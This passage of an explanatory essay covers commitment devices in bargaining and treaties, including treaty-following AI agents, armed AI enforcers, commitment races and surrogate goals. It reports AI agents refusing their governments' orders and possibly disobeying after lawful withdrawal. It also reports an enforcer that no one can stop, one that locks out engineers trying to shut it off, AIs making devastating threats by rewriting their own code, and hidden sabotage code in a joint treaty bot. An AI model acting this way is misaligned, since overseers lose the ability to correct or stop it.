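Dividing the work creates a subtler loophole. If ten agents each perform one harmless step of an illegal operation, each may conclude that its step is lawful. A government could also give the forbidden task to another department, a private company or its own human staff. If a state promises to share its profits from AI, its agents could earn the money through a foreign company and pay it directly to favoured citizens, leaving nothing in the treasury to share.

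If an agent breaks the treaty anyway, the other parties need to know who is responsible. Some writers have suggested making AI agents legal persons. *Treaty-Following AI* opposes this at the international level because it would separate the agent from its government, which could then blame the agent. The paper relies instead on the 2001 articles on state responsibility written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its control.

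One difficulty is that the Commission's commentary requires an act of a state to involve "some action or omission by a human being". *Treaty-Following AI* treats this condition as easy to meet, since people deploy the agents and instruct them. The parties could remove any doubt by accepting responsibility in the treaty. The agents would follow the treaty's text, and refuse instructions that violate it, whether or not a breach had legal consequences.

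#### Amendment and withdrawal

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agents could make "nearly irrevocable" commitments possible, such as promises to share the future benefits of AI. But it leaves open when a party should be able to withdraw, suspend its duties or exempt itself from particular provisions. It treats different versions of a treaty as manageable, as long as each agent knows which version applies to its government. Amendments could reach the agents through retraining or through a database that they consult.

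The difficulty is deciding who controls that database. If a government can free its agents by announcing its withdrawal from the treaty, the commitment lasts only as long as the notice period. Otherwise, the agents may keep disobeying the government after it has lawfully left.

The same question arises when a government replaces its agents. The treaty could require each generation of agents to make the next one follow the treaty, but the agents would then need extensive access to the government's AI research. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that governments are unlikely to allow this, and that the access would be dangerous if an agent were unreliable.

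### A shared enforcer that controls weapons

Agents that refuse illegal orders can't stop a government that uses other means, but a treaty bot with its own weapons might. Assadi credits the idea of treaty bots to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Assadi mainly worries that one side might sabotage the joint project. He cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write code that looks innocent to experts but contains a hidden trick. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, on a disarmament scenario in which inspectors would measure an object and learn only whether it was a nuclear weapon. The contestants had to write software that behaved correctly in tests but later accepted fake warheads as real, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The parties to a treaty bot would face the same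 danger on a much larger scale, and it is also hard in general to check what a neural network will do.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a version that relies on existing armies and police. A single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an advanced AI system to understand and enforce it. The power then designs all military and police AI systems and robots to obey the constitution, consult the central system in disputes, and stop anyone from building forces that are not loyal to it.

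Two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would also need a way to verify that it bound every military and police system in both countries, because one unbound army could be enough to overthrow the arrangement. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to understand an AI system from its internal workings. He expects both countries would want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

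Besides upholding individual treaties, such an enforcer might end security competition, in which states arm because they fear one another. They stay armed because a state that disarms alone can rely only on its neighbours' promises not to take advantage. The American states once created an authority over themselves by forming a federal government.

Rival great powers have never done this, partly because each would have to trust the people in charge. They might trust an AI system more easily if they could check its rules and be confident that the rules would not change. Leaders might also get used to the idea gradually, as AI systems came to run more of their armed forces and economies. Rivals with opposed goals could still agree to hold a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would. But a side that valued its enemy's suffering for its own sake might prefer to fight.

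Peace of this kind could be unfair. It would favour whoever held the most power when the parties signed, and leaders could use the same forces against their own citizens.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What triggers enforcement | What the machine controls | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | A complaint by one party, unless the Council votes to keep the sanctions lifted | Nothing, because people apply the rule | Governments that refuse to apply the sanctions |
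| Smart treaty | A signal from the arbiter | The deposits | The arbiter, by staying silent, or the people who run the network |
| Treaty-following agents | An agent's judgement that an order would breach the treaty | The agent's own actions | The government, by retraining or replacing its agents or using people instead |
| Shared armed enforcer | The enforcer's judgement that a party has broken the treaty | Weapons and police | Possibly nobody, unless the parties build in a way to stop it |

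The first two arrangements make the consequences of a breach worse for a government, so they fail if it is willing to accept those consequences. The third leaves the government with less help. Only a shared enforcer with enough force could stop a determined government, but it could also stop a government that was right about the treaty when the enforcer was wrong.

### Whether states could build the enforcer in time

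Critics of the idea that AI could end security competition object that AI will also make power shift faster, which makes commitment problems worse. Powell's model shows why in the earlier example of a disputed territory, where state A's chance of winning a war was about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The jump would raise A's expected payoff from war by 0.32, more than the 0.2 that peace would save, so B attacked first.

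If A's chance of winning rose by only 0.1 a year, the same change would take four years. A's expected payoff from war would then rise by 0.08 a year, slowly enough for B to keep bargaining safely. AI that compressed the four years into one could cause a war that slower progress would have avoided.

A joint enforcer would remove B's reason to attack, but only if it was ready before A became strong. Suppose B can expect 0.56 from fighting now. If B waits and the enforcer is ready in time, B is guaranteed 0.6 under a permanent division. If the enforcer is not ready, B will have to accept 0.44 once A is strong. Assuming B cares little about the short wait, it will hold off only if it thinks the enforcer has at least a 75% chance of being ready in time.

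Higher stakes can make B less willing to wait. If a stronger A would destroy B instead of offering it 0.44, B would need to be about 93% sure of the enforcer before it would wait. Critics warn of this danger when they say that a race for lasting dominance could end in war before anyone has built an enforcer. Announcing the project might not help, since B could suspect that A was negotiating to gain time.

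But AI could also make war more destructive, which would make B more willing to wait. If war destroyed 60% of the territory's value instead of 20%, B could expect only 0.28 from fighting now. B would then wait as long as the enforcer had at least a 47% chance of being ready, even if B faced destruction without it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The parties could also begin with a narrow agreement that slows A's rise, for instance by limiting its most powerful weapons for a few years. In the model, spreading the change over four years is enough to keep the peace without an armed enforcer. A would have reason to accept, because it can expect only 0.24 from a war today. B would still need to be able to verify that A was keeping to the slower pace and detect a breach in time to respond.

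## What happens when incompatible commitments meet

Two states without a shared enforcer can still bind themselves separately, and their commitments may clash, as the buyer's and seller's did in Schelling's example of bargaining by post. The risk of a clash depends on how much a party gains by being the only one to commit.

Suppose two parties have 100 to divide. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or wait, and neither sees the other's choice until both are final. Party 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

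| | Party 2 waits | Party 2 demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Party 1 demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. In two of its equilibria exactly one party commits, but the parties cannot settle which one. In the third, each commits with probability 0.2. A party that commits gets 60 if the other waits and nothing if the other also commits, so it averages 0.8 × 60 = 48. A party that waits gets 50 if the other also waits and 40 if the other commits, which also averages 48. Both commit in 4% of cases.

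If the locked-in demand is 80 instead of 60, each party commits with probability 0.6. Both commit in 36% of cases and get nothing, and each party averages 32 overall. For any demand *x* between 50 and 100, the probability of committing is (*x* − 50)/50 and the average payoff is *x*(100 − *x*)/50. Both parties would be better off if neither could commit, because each would then get 50.

The game fixes the demand in advance. If party 1 could choose its own demand, it might ask for far more than 60, since an opponent that has waited would rather accept 1 than nothing. If the opponent waits 80% of the time, demanding 99 gets party 1 an average of 79.2. Economists have therefore studied games in which the parties choose their demands and a commitment may fail.

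### Commitments that may not hold

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models bargainers who state demands before they know how much backing down would harm them. If the demands clash, each bargainer learns how great that harm would be and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they deadlock and get nothing.

In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) reproduced Crawford's results in a simpler game. Backing down costs a party either nothing or, with probability *q*, so much that it never will. If both back down, they split the disputed amount. For any *q* there is an equilibrium in which each demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and they deadlock with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.2, each demands 60 of 100, they get nothing 4% of the time, and each averages 48. If *q* is 0.6, the figures are 80, 36% and 32. These match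 the demand game exactly, although here both parties always make the high demand and chance determines who can back down.

Crawford found that deadlock is hardest to avoid when commitments seldom hold. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock if *q*, the chance that a commitment holds, is below one half. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and both parties ask for 50. If one party raises its demand to 60, it gets 60 when only its own commitment holds, 50 when only the other's does, 55 when neither does and nothing when both do. That averages 52.8, which is more than 50, so the even split does not last. If *q* were 0.9, the same move would end in deadlock 81% of the time.

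In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached the bleaker conclusion that each party can have reason to demand everything even when both will probably get nothing. In their model, committing has a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, which they split evenly if neither is bound. Party 2 demands everything, and its commitment has a 90% chance of holding. Party 1 then averages $5 by waiting. If it demands everything too, it averages $9.50, because it gets $100 in the 9% of cases where only its own commitment holds and $50 in the 1% where neither does. It will therefore commit if doing so costs less than $4.50. Party 2 has the same incentive, so both commit, and 81% of the time both commitments hold and neither party gets anything.

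The cost makes conflict more likely because it rules out a peaceful alternative. If both parties planned to commit to 50, either could save the cost by not committing, since the other's commitment would still leave it 50. But a party that expects the other not to commit will demand everything. When commitments never fail, there are also two outcomes in which one party takes the whole 100, because the other would gain nothing by committing and so saves the cost. When commitments can fail, these two outcomes disappear and only the clash remains.

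Dutta objects that this result depends on an odd device that sometimes forces its owner to back down whatever the other party does. A party that merely had a low cost of backing down would still hold firm if it saw the other giving way. Real costs also vary in size. When they do, demanding more strengthens the other party's commitment, because it leaves that party with less to gain by conceding. Dutta found that this effect prevents deadlock if both parties face the same unknown cost and learn it almost exactly before they decide.

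Whether commitments clash also depends on how long they last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), the parties take turns making offers and choose new commitments in every round. The party making an offer then has no reason to commit, because it can propose to keep whatever the other's commitment leaves. They agree at once, and the party receiving the first offer does slightly better. If each round of delay reduces the value to both parties by 10% and many rounds are possible, the first proposer gets about 47% and the other about 53%. The clash in the 2008 model requires commitments that the parties cannot revise between rounds.

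In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), parties can also make new demands after a deadlock, and the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. If the parties would always abandon a plan when both preferred another, they agree immediately. Otherwise, they may begin with extreme demands and soften them over time, so they still reach a deal but lose something through the delay.

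When many parties bargain, the voting rule can determine whether commitments cause delay. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone must consent, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and an efficient one exists only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A majority can leave out a member who demands too much, but when a treaty needs every signature, each party can back its commitment with a veto.

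People in a laboratory have handled the power to commit better than the models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had one player propose a division of €12 and another accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. A purely selfish responder who could commit beforehand should have demanded €10, but responders asked for about half. When both players could commit, both tended to commit to an even split. In late rounds, they lost almost no money through failure to agree, whereas without commitments responders kept rejecting low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a wish for equal opportunity best explain this. The players also had an obvious even split to agree on and several rounds to learn.

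### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, feared that advanced AI systems would have neither advantage. He described a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing before the others, so all commit too early. It arises among agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, however the threat came about, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others choose.

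More thought would help an agent make a better commitment, but every delay gives the others a chance to commit first. The agents would gain as a group by learning about the world and one another before committing, but because each gains by committing sooner, they may fix their policies while still ignorant or unwise.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they measure bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the highest product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The first standard gives each 50. The second gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could get twice as much as B. If A follows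 the second standard and B the first, each will regard the other's demand as bullying. They might discover their disagreement only when they meet years later, and then fight because neither can back down.

Which agent counts as first in such a race depends on what each knows about the other's commitment when making its own, not on who commits earlier. If A commits at nine and B commits at ten without having heard, neither counts as first. If B commits at nine but can predict what A will commit to at ten, B may adapt to it in advance, and A then has the leader's advantage although it acts later. An agent can therefore lose the race by thinking about its rival, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

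One objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, while few people can bind themselves to lifelong revenge at will. Others might also be able to verify the change, and a powerful system might have little fear of retaliation or a bad reputation. Another objection is that an agent rash enough to enter such a race would also accept other arguments for acting in haste, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he is not certain that the problem is big.

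### Refusing unfair demands part of the time

A party that accepts any demand invites extreme ones, but if it rejects every unfair demand, it loses the whole deal each time. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a compromise that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a work of fiction. The party accepts unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If it considers 50 fair and the other side demands 60, it accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other side then averages just under 50, which is less than it would get by asking for 50. The party accepts a demand for 80 less often, with a probability slightly below five eighths.

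If a refusal also hurts the party making the demand, fewer refusals are needed to deter threats. Suppose that in a game of Chicken a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100 to each. A driver can then give way to threats 97% of the time, and the other driver will still do worse on average by threatening than by accepting the fair outcome.

The method also limits the damage from honest disagreement about fairness. In the dispute between A and B, B could accept A's demand for 67 just under three quarters of the time, so they would fail to agree in about a quarter of cases instead of every time.

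This policy is harder to apply when the other side can come back with a better offer. Suppose a party demands 90, the responder accepts five times in nine, and after each refusal the party offers an even split, which the responder accepts. The party then averages about 72, so greed is still profitable. The responder can prevent this by treating its refusals as final, but it will then lose some good deals when the other side improves its offer for honest reasons, such as new information about what the goods are worth. The responder also has to know the other side's payoffs. If it knows nothing about them, the essay recommends refusing outright.

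DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), makes the more basic objection that the policy discourages a demand only if the other side knows about it and responds to it. The other side may have committed earlier, expecting to meet a different policy. Suppose A believes that 70% of the parties it might meet will accept any demand that leaves them something, and that the other 30% refuse part of the time. A then expects about 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 from locking in a demand for 80, so it does. If it meets a party that refuses part of the time, both sides get nothing three times in eight.

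The responder cannot assume that A will adapt. To avoid exploitation, it made its own policy independent of A's demand, and A may have done the same for the same reason. DiGiovanni argues that high capability may not lead all agents to converge on one way of bargaining. They may have to commit before they become that capable, and agents with the same theory of rational choice can still start from different beliefs about whom they will meet.

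Some decision theorists would replace commitments with "updateless" reasoning, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. This could spare an agent from a commitment it made only because it overlooked something. However, DiGiovanni notes that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing simultaneous Chicken, and each will demand more if it initially believed the other was likely to give way. He still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and argues only that these particular reasons for confidence are weak.

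Yudkowsky earlier suggested that each party list fallback outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both parties, so neither gains by exaggerating what it thinks is fair. If the lists share an outcome, the parties lose a little but avoid a fight. DiGiovanni objects that a party that expects the other side to give in anyway may refuse to take part, for fear that a safe way out of the conflict would encourage the other side to demand more.

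### A delay before commitments bind

A party could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with another. But another party that knew this would lock in a high demand and wait for the withdrawal. A proposal called the boomerang protocol tries to solve this by letting only the later party make its decision depend on the earlier party's. The name comes from the image of a driver who throws out the steering wheel and gets one chance to catch it when it flies back.

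The parties would make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records the time of each:

1. A party publishes a commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed period.
2. Before the period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment.
3. A party whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the decision of the party whose period ends earlier.
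4. When the periods are over, the parties open their decisions and the system applies them.

In the demand game, suppose party 1 demands 60 at noon and party 2 also demands 60 a second later, before learning of party 1's demand. Party 2 then has time to notice the clash and submit the decision "withdraw unless party 1 withdraws". Party 1 keeps its demand, so party 1 gets 60 and party 2 gets 40, instead of both getting nothing.

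The decisions must stay secret until they are final. Otherwise a party could start a second race by announcing early that it would never withdraw. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon can cancel the commitment, so a party that shows its decision to its rival lets the rival cancel it. But a party could hand the decision to a trusted agent who keeps the proof hidden, and then announce it anyway.

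Party 2 might also refuse to withdraw, hoping that party 1 will back down or that refusing will build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol makes refusal less tempting because both parties know who was first, but it cannot prevent it. Its greatest weakness is that parties can make commitments outside the shared system. It works only if commitments are easier to make or more believable inside the system, or if enough participants agree to penalise outside commitments. Parties also still benefit from publishing first, though a hasty commitment does less harm if its maker can withdraw it.

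### Whether superintelligence would solve the problem

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not need to rush into a commitment, because an agent comes under pressure only when it learns of the other side's commitment. It could therefore take as long as it liked to choose a reasonable demand, commit to it, and only then look at what the other side had done. Both sides would know that extreme demands risk disaster, so they would aim for something close to an even split.

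A graded punishment would keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. In the essay's example, two parties each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls below 51%. Each punishes the other for punishing, so the losses build up, but they stop when each has 47%. In total, 6% of the pie is destroyed because the parties' claims overlapped by 2%.

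The extra punishment discourages a party from demanding 70% on the chance that the other has asked for only 30%. But the losses are small only when the demands are nearly compatible. If both parties demanded 60% under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20%, and if both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left for either.

Within days the essay's author found a flaw that might be fatal. A party could add an exception to its commitment, giving in to anyone who made a rigid demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a damaging fight, and it couldn't encourage such demands because the parties making them wouldn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, those who commit blindly will win, and the race to commit begins again. The author also became less sure that an agent could avoid imagining its rival accurately before committing, and then claimed only that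 graded punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Making the same demands with less damage

These remedies all require the parties' demands to be compatible, or nearly so. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. It changes what happens when their demands clash, so the parties can keep those demands and still disagree about what is fair.

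A surrogate goal, an idea Baumann proposed in 2017, can work this way. Suppose a company lets an AI delegate handle extortion threats. A criminal demands 30 and threatens to burn down a warehouse worth 100. For him, the effort and risk of burning it would be equivalent to losing 5. The company gives the delegate a new goal, which makes it care about the burning of a certain stack of worthless paper exactly as much as the burning of the warehouse. The criminal can now threaten to burn the paper instead, with effort and risk equivalent to losing only 1.

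If the delegate pays 70% of the time in either case, the company's average loss falls from 51 to 21, because only paper burns when the delegate refuses. The criminal's average gain rises from 19.5 to 20.7. If the delegate pays only 20% of the time, the company's loss falls from 86 to 6 and the criminal's gain rises from 2 to 5.2. Both sides do better as long as the delegate sometimes refuses, so they need not agree on how often it will pay.

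Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). In their model, the players agree to give their delegates altered goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The players can prove that the game with altered goals will be better for everyone than the original, without predicting how either game will end.

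The criminal has to believe that the delegate really cares about the paper. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that this requires a good understanding of how the delegate makes decisions, which seems unachievable when the decision-makers are people with their own stake in the result. In 2025 they showed that players can sometimes do without this understanding by making commitments that others can verify afterwards from the players' actions alone.

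In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic claim, and each expects to win. No single settlement can satisfy both, so they agree to write their choices on slips of paper and follow rules set beforehand for each possible result. If both slips say "navy", they draw lots between war and joint control, so war happens only some of the time. Each country can write what it would have done anyway, and each can see whether the other then keeps to the agreement.

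*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a smaller example. Two players play Chicken, but player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for him. The table shows the payoffs in the original game and in the game with slips, with player 1's first.

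| What they choose | Original game | Same choices on paper | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between crashing and both swerving |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 4 |

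Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a player who would have dared in the original game has the same reasons to write "dare" on the slip, and no outcome is worse for either player. In tests on randomly generated games, improvements were much more common and larger with payments like these than with earlier methods. If the players can also bet with outsiders on what each player will write, an improvement exists in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

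A player might still take a slip of paper less seriously than a real choice, for example by daring more often because a crash has become less likely. The theory rules this out by assuming that players respond only to the structure of the payoffs.

### Renegotiation and the temptation to demand more

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that can read each other and renegotiate. A program that can renegotiate still makes the same initial demand as it would have made without renegotiation. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes an outcome better than conflict, and they accept it if their proposals match.

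In the demand game, two such programs that had both demanded 60 could settle for 40 each, the same as either would have got by waiting. If each party still committed with probability 0.2, its average payoff would rise from 48 to 49.6. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé identify conditions under which each party would prefer to renegotiate. These include a fallback that is no better than giving in completely, because the other side then gains nothing by holding out for it.

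But a party that knows about the fallback beforehand may choose a different demand. Once a clash gives each party 40 instead of nothing, demanding 60 is never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other party waits. Both parties then commit every time and get 40 each, less than the 48 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing. The fallback hurts neither party if their strategies stay the same, but it can leave both worse off if it changes which strategies they choose.

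Surrogate goals have the same weakness. A company that expects to lose only paper has reason to tell its delegate never to pay. A criminal who foresees this will go back to threatening the warehouse. The company therefore has to give the delegate the surrogate goal first, then let the delegate, which now cares about the paper, decide when to pay. If the company sets its bargaining policy before it adopts the goal, the criminal has more reason to suspect that the prospect of a harmless threat influenced the policy.

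An opportunity for a safe Pareto improvement can thus disappear before anyone has considered using it. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, set out to study how this might happen. Its researchers think advanced AI systems would probably use such improvements without help, but they see a reason for humans to work on the problem anyway, because people or earlier AI systems might make a mistake that later systems could not undo. They plan to test whether current models endorse commitments that would close off the option, though they admit that the results may not carry over to future models. So far they have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

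A sensible safety rule could be one such mistake. Suppose a developer forbids its AI system to change its own values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would spare both sides further destruction. The developer could allow surrogate goals when no human can be reached, but would then have to trust the system to recognise when that exception applied.

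## How a commitment outlasts the wish to keep it

How long a commitment lasts depends partly on who regrets it. Few commitments outlast everyone who wanted them, though the developer's rule against changing an AI system's values might.

Often only one party to a commitment stops wanting to keep it. A borrower who has spent the money would rather not repay it, but the lender still wants it back. Binding commitments exist for this situation. When every party would rather cancel, enforcing the agreement helps none of them. A commitment can also last longer than the people who made it and bind others who never agreed to it, as an old treaty does. Those people usually inherit both the duty to keep the commitment and the power to cancel it, but sometimes they inherit only the duty.

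### Why shared regret usually ends an agreement

Parties who all regret an agreement can renegotiate it, replacing or cancelling it with everyone's consent. This helps them, but it weakens any commitment they made in order to influence someone else.

Suppose countries A and B want to stop country C from seizing an island. They sign a treaty that obliges both to cut off trade with C if it seizes the island. The embargo would hurt C badly, but it would not win the island back, and A and B would each lose 2. If only one of the two breaks the treaty, it must pay 3 to the other.

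| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C leaves the island alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C seizes it, A and B keep trading | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| C seizes it, A and B impose the embargo | −6 | −6 | −5 |

If C seizes the island, A would save 2 by continuing to trade but would owe B 3, so it keeps the treaty. B reasons the same way. But if they cancel the treaty together, neither owes anything and each gets −4 instead of −6. C can work this out beforehand, so it seizes the island.

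The treaty can still deter C if cancelling it is hard enough. If *r* is the chance that A and B will cancel, C's expected payoff from seizing the island is 3*r* − 5(1 − *r*), which is positive only when *r* is above 5/8.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied the same problem in business. A firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market, for instance by committing to produce so much that a newcomer would lose money. Once the newcomer has entered, the firm and its workers would both gain by cutting output, so they change the contract. The newcomer foresees this and enters. Dewatripont found that such a contract can't deter entry if the firm and its workers have the same information. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* distinguishes contracts from capital investment, because a firm that has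 built an oversized factory can't undo it by agreement.

Private information can protect a contract from renegotiation. In Dewatripont's model, if the firm or its workers know something the other side doesn't, high output can survive, because a deal to reduce it may give the informed side a reason to lie.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show how this can happen in a bargaining game. In a version with simple numbers, a man proposes how to divide 4 units with a woman. He can offer her 1 or 3, and if she refuses, both get nothing. She would accept 1, so he offers 1. Now suppose an insurer agrees, for a small fee, to pay her 1.2 whenever she refuses an offer. She would then refuse 1, so he has to offer 3.

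If he offers 1 anyway, she and the insurer would both gain by changing their contract. The insurer could pay her 0.5 to accept, which would give her 1.5 and save the insurer 0.7. A proposer who expected this would keep offering 1. But if the insurer can't see the offer, she could also ask for the 0.5 after an offer of 3, which she would have accepted without the payment. An insurer that suspects this won't change the contract, so her threat to refuse remains credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a game in which the same ignorance doesn't help, and the only outcome left is the one backward induction predicts without a contract.

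Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between an employer and an employee can influence a rival who can't see it. He found that it can't if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing someone, and that the employer and employee have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, clauses meant only to motivate the employee or share risk can also commit the employee. For example, a rival may expect a salesman to fight hard for customers because firms usually pay salesmen by commission.

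### Making a contract hard to change

The simplest remedy would be a clause that forbids any change, but courts generally won't enforce one. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, quote the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the law should let experienced parties make contracts they can't modify, because that restriction sometimes benefits both sides.

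Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, replied that parties can already get much the same effect. They can agree that if they change the contract, they will give whatever they gain to a trust with many beneficiaries. A and B would save 4 between them by cancelling the embargo, so they could promise to pay 4 to such a trust if they cancel. If they owed the money to one person, that person would get nothing unless they cancelled, so would accept 1 to release them. Making a deal with thousands of beneficiaries is much harder, as it was for the seller in Schelling's example who had to buy out many separate bets.

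Davis found no sign that anyone uses trusts for this purpose, although common financial contracts contain the main elements. He concluded that very few parties would gain much from a contract they couldn't change, because it would be inflexible and asking for one might make the other side suspicious. People who do want to limit renegotiation have other methods. Several professional sports leagues, for example, restrict it through collective agreements that cover every team and player.

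Attar and colleagues propose a contract that allows renegotiation but makes it unprofitable. Suppose a manager will get $100,000 if a product succeeds and $40,000 if it fails. If she works hard, it succeeds three times in four, so her average pay is $85,000. Once the work is done, the bonus only exposes her to risk. She would swap her uncertain pay for a guaranteed $80,000, and the owner would save $5,000 on average. But if she expects this swap from the start, she has no reason to work hard.

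Their remedy is a contract that reacts to an offer of this kind:

1. If the owner proposes new terms, the manager can secretly report this to the contract, which runs as a program.
2. The program tosses a fair coin and shows only her the result. One side raises her pay under the original contract and the other lowers it.
3. She accepts the owner's offer only if the toss went against her.

If the toss changes her pay by $20,000 either way, an offer of $80,000 costs the owner an average of $92,500, because he pays $80,000 when she accepts and an average of $105,000 when she refuses. He does better by leaving the contract alone. She has no reason to report an offer he hasn't made, because this would only add risk to her pay. Attar and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of this problem, a suitable coin toss gives the parties the same result as if renegotiation were impossible. The messages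 must stay secret until the contract pays out and then become verifiable, which sealed cryptographic commitments on a blockchain make possible.

Holden and Malani argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* that a blockchain could make some contracts impossible to renegotiate. But this depends on the people who run the network, as the reversal of the DAO theft showed.

### When shared regret is not enough

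To end an agreement they all regret, the parties have to agree on the change, convince the enforcer that they have agreed, and get the enforcer to accept the change. To see how this can fail, suppose A and B give a machine control of their ports to carry out the embargo.

The designers of a machine-enforced commitment may have forgotten to include a way to cancel it. A court would still let the parties cancel, because it starts from the principle that they can, but a machine keeps enforcing the commitment unless someone has built that principle in.

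A and B may also have left out the option to cancel on purpose. If they could stop the embargo with a joint order, C could seize the island and then threaten to bomb them until they signed one, or forge their signatures. If they couldn't cancel the embargo, C would have nothing to gain from such a threat. But A and B also couldn't end it if a friendly government took power in C and they both wanted to help that government.

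Countries can lose the ability to cancel a commitment. A fire might destroy the only device that can sign the order, or country B might split in two, with each half claiming the right to sign. Successors are especially at risk of being unable to cancel, because the machine may accept only the original leaders' signatures. The successors would still have to keep the embargo.

Sometimes outsiders have rights under an agreement and want it to continue after the parties no longer do. If A and B have promised the islanders that the embargo will last until C leaves, and the machine lets the islanders hold them to that promise, A and B also need the islanders' consent to end it early.

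Finally, the enforcer may treat any attempt to change the agreement as a violation. A machine built to prevent evasion of the embargo might lock out the engineers who came to switch it off. A and B might build it this way because one country could otherwise escape its duties by pretending that both had agreed to cancel. But if both did want to cancel, they would have to overpower the enforcer, whereas in the other cases they might just unplug it.

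### Argentina's currency board

A commitment can also continue because leaving it, though possible, is very expensive. In 1990 prices in Argentina rose by more than 2,000%. The next year Congress passed a law that fixed the exchange rate, soon expressed as one peso to one US dollar, and required the central bank to hold reserves against the money it issued. This arrangement, known as a currency board, stopped the government from printing money to cover its deficits. By 1994 inflation was below 5%.

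People relied on the promise, as the government had hoped. Most bank loans and deposits were soon in dollars, even though most borrowers earned pesos. A shopkeeper who earned 1,000 pesos a month and owed $20,000 had a debt of 20 months' income. At three pesos to the dollar, she would owe 60 months' income. Every new dollar loan therefore increased the harm a devaluation would do, which made the promise more credible but also harder to abandon.

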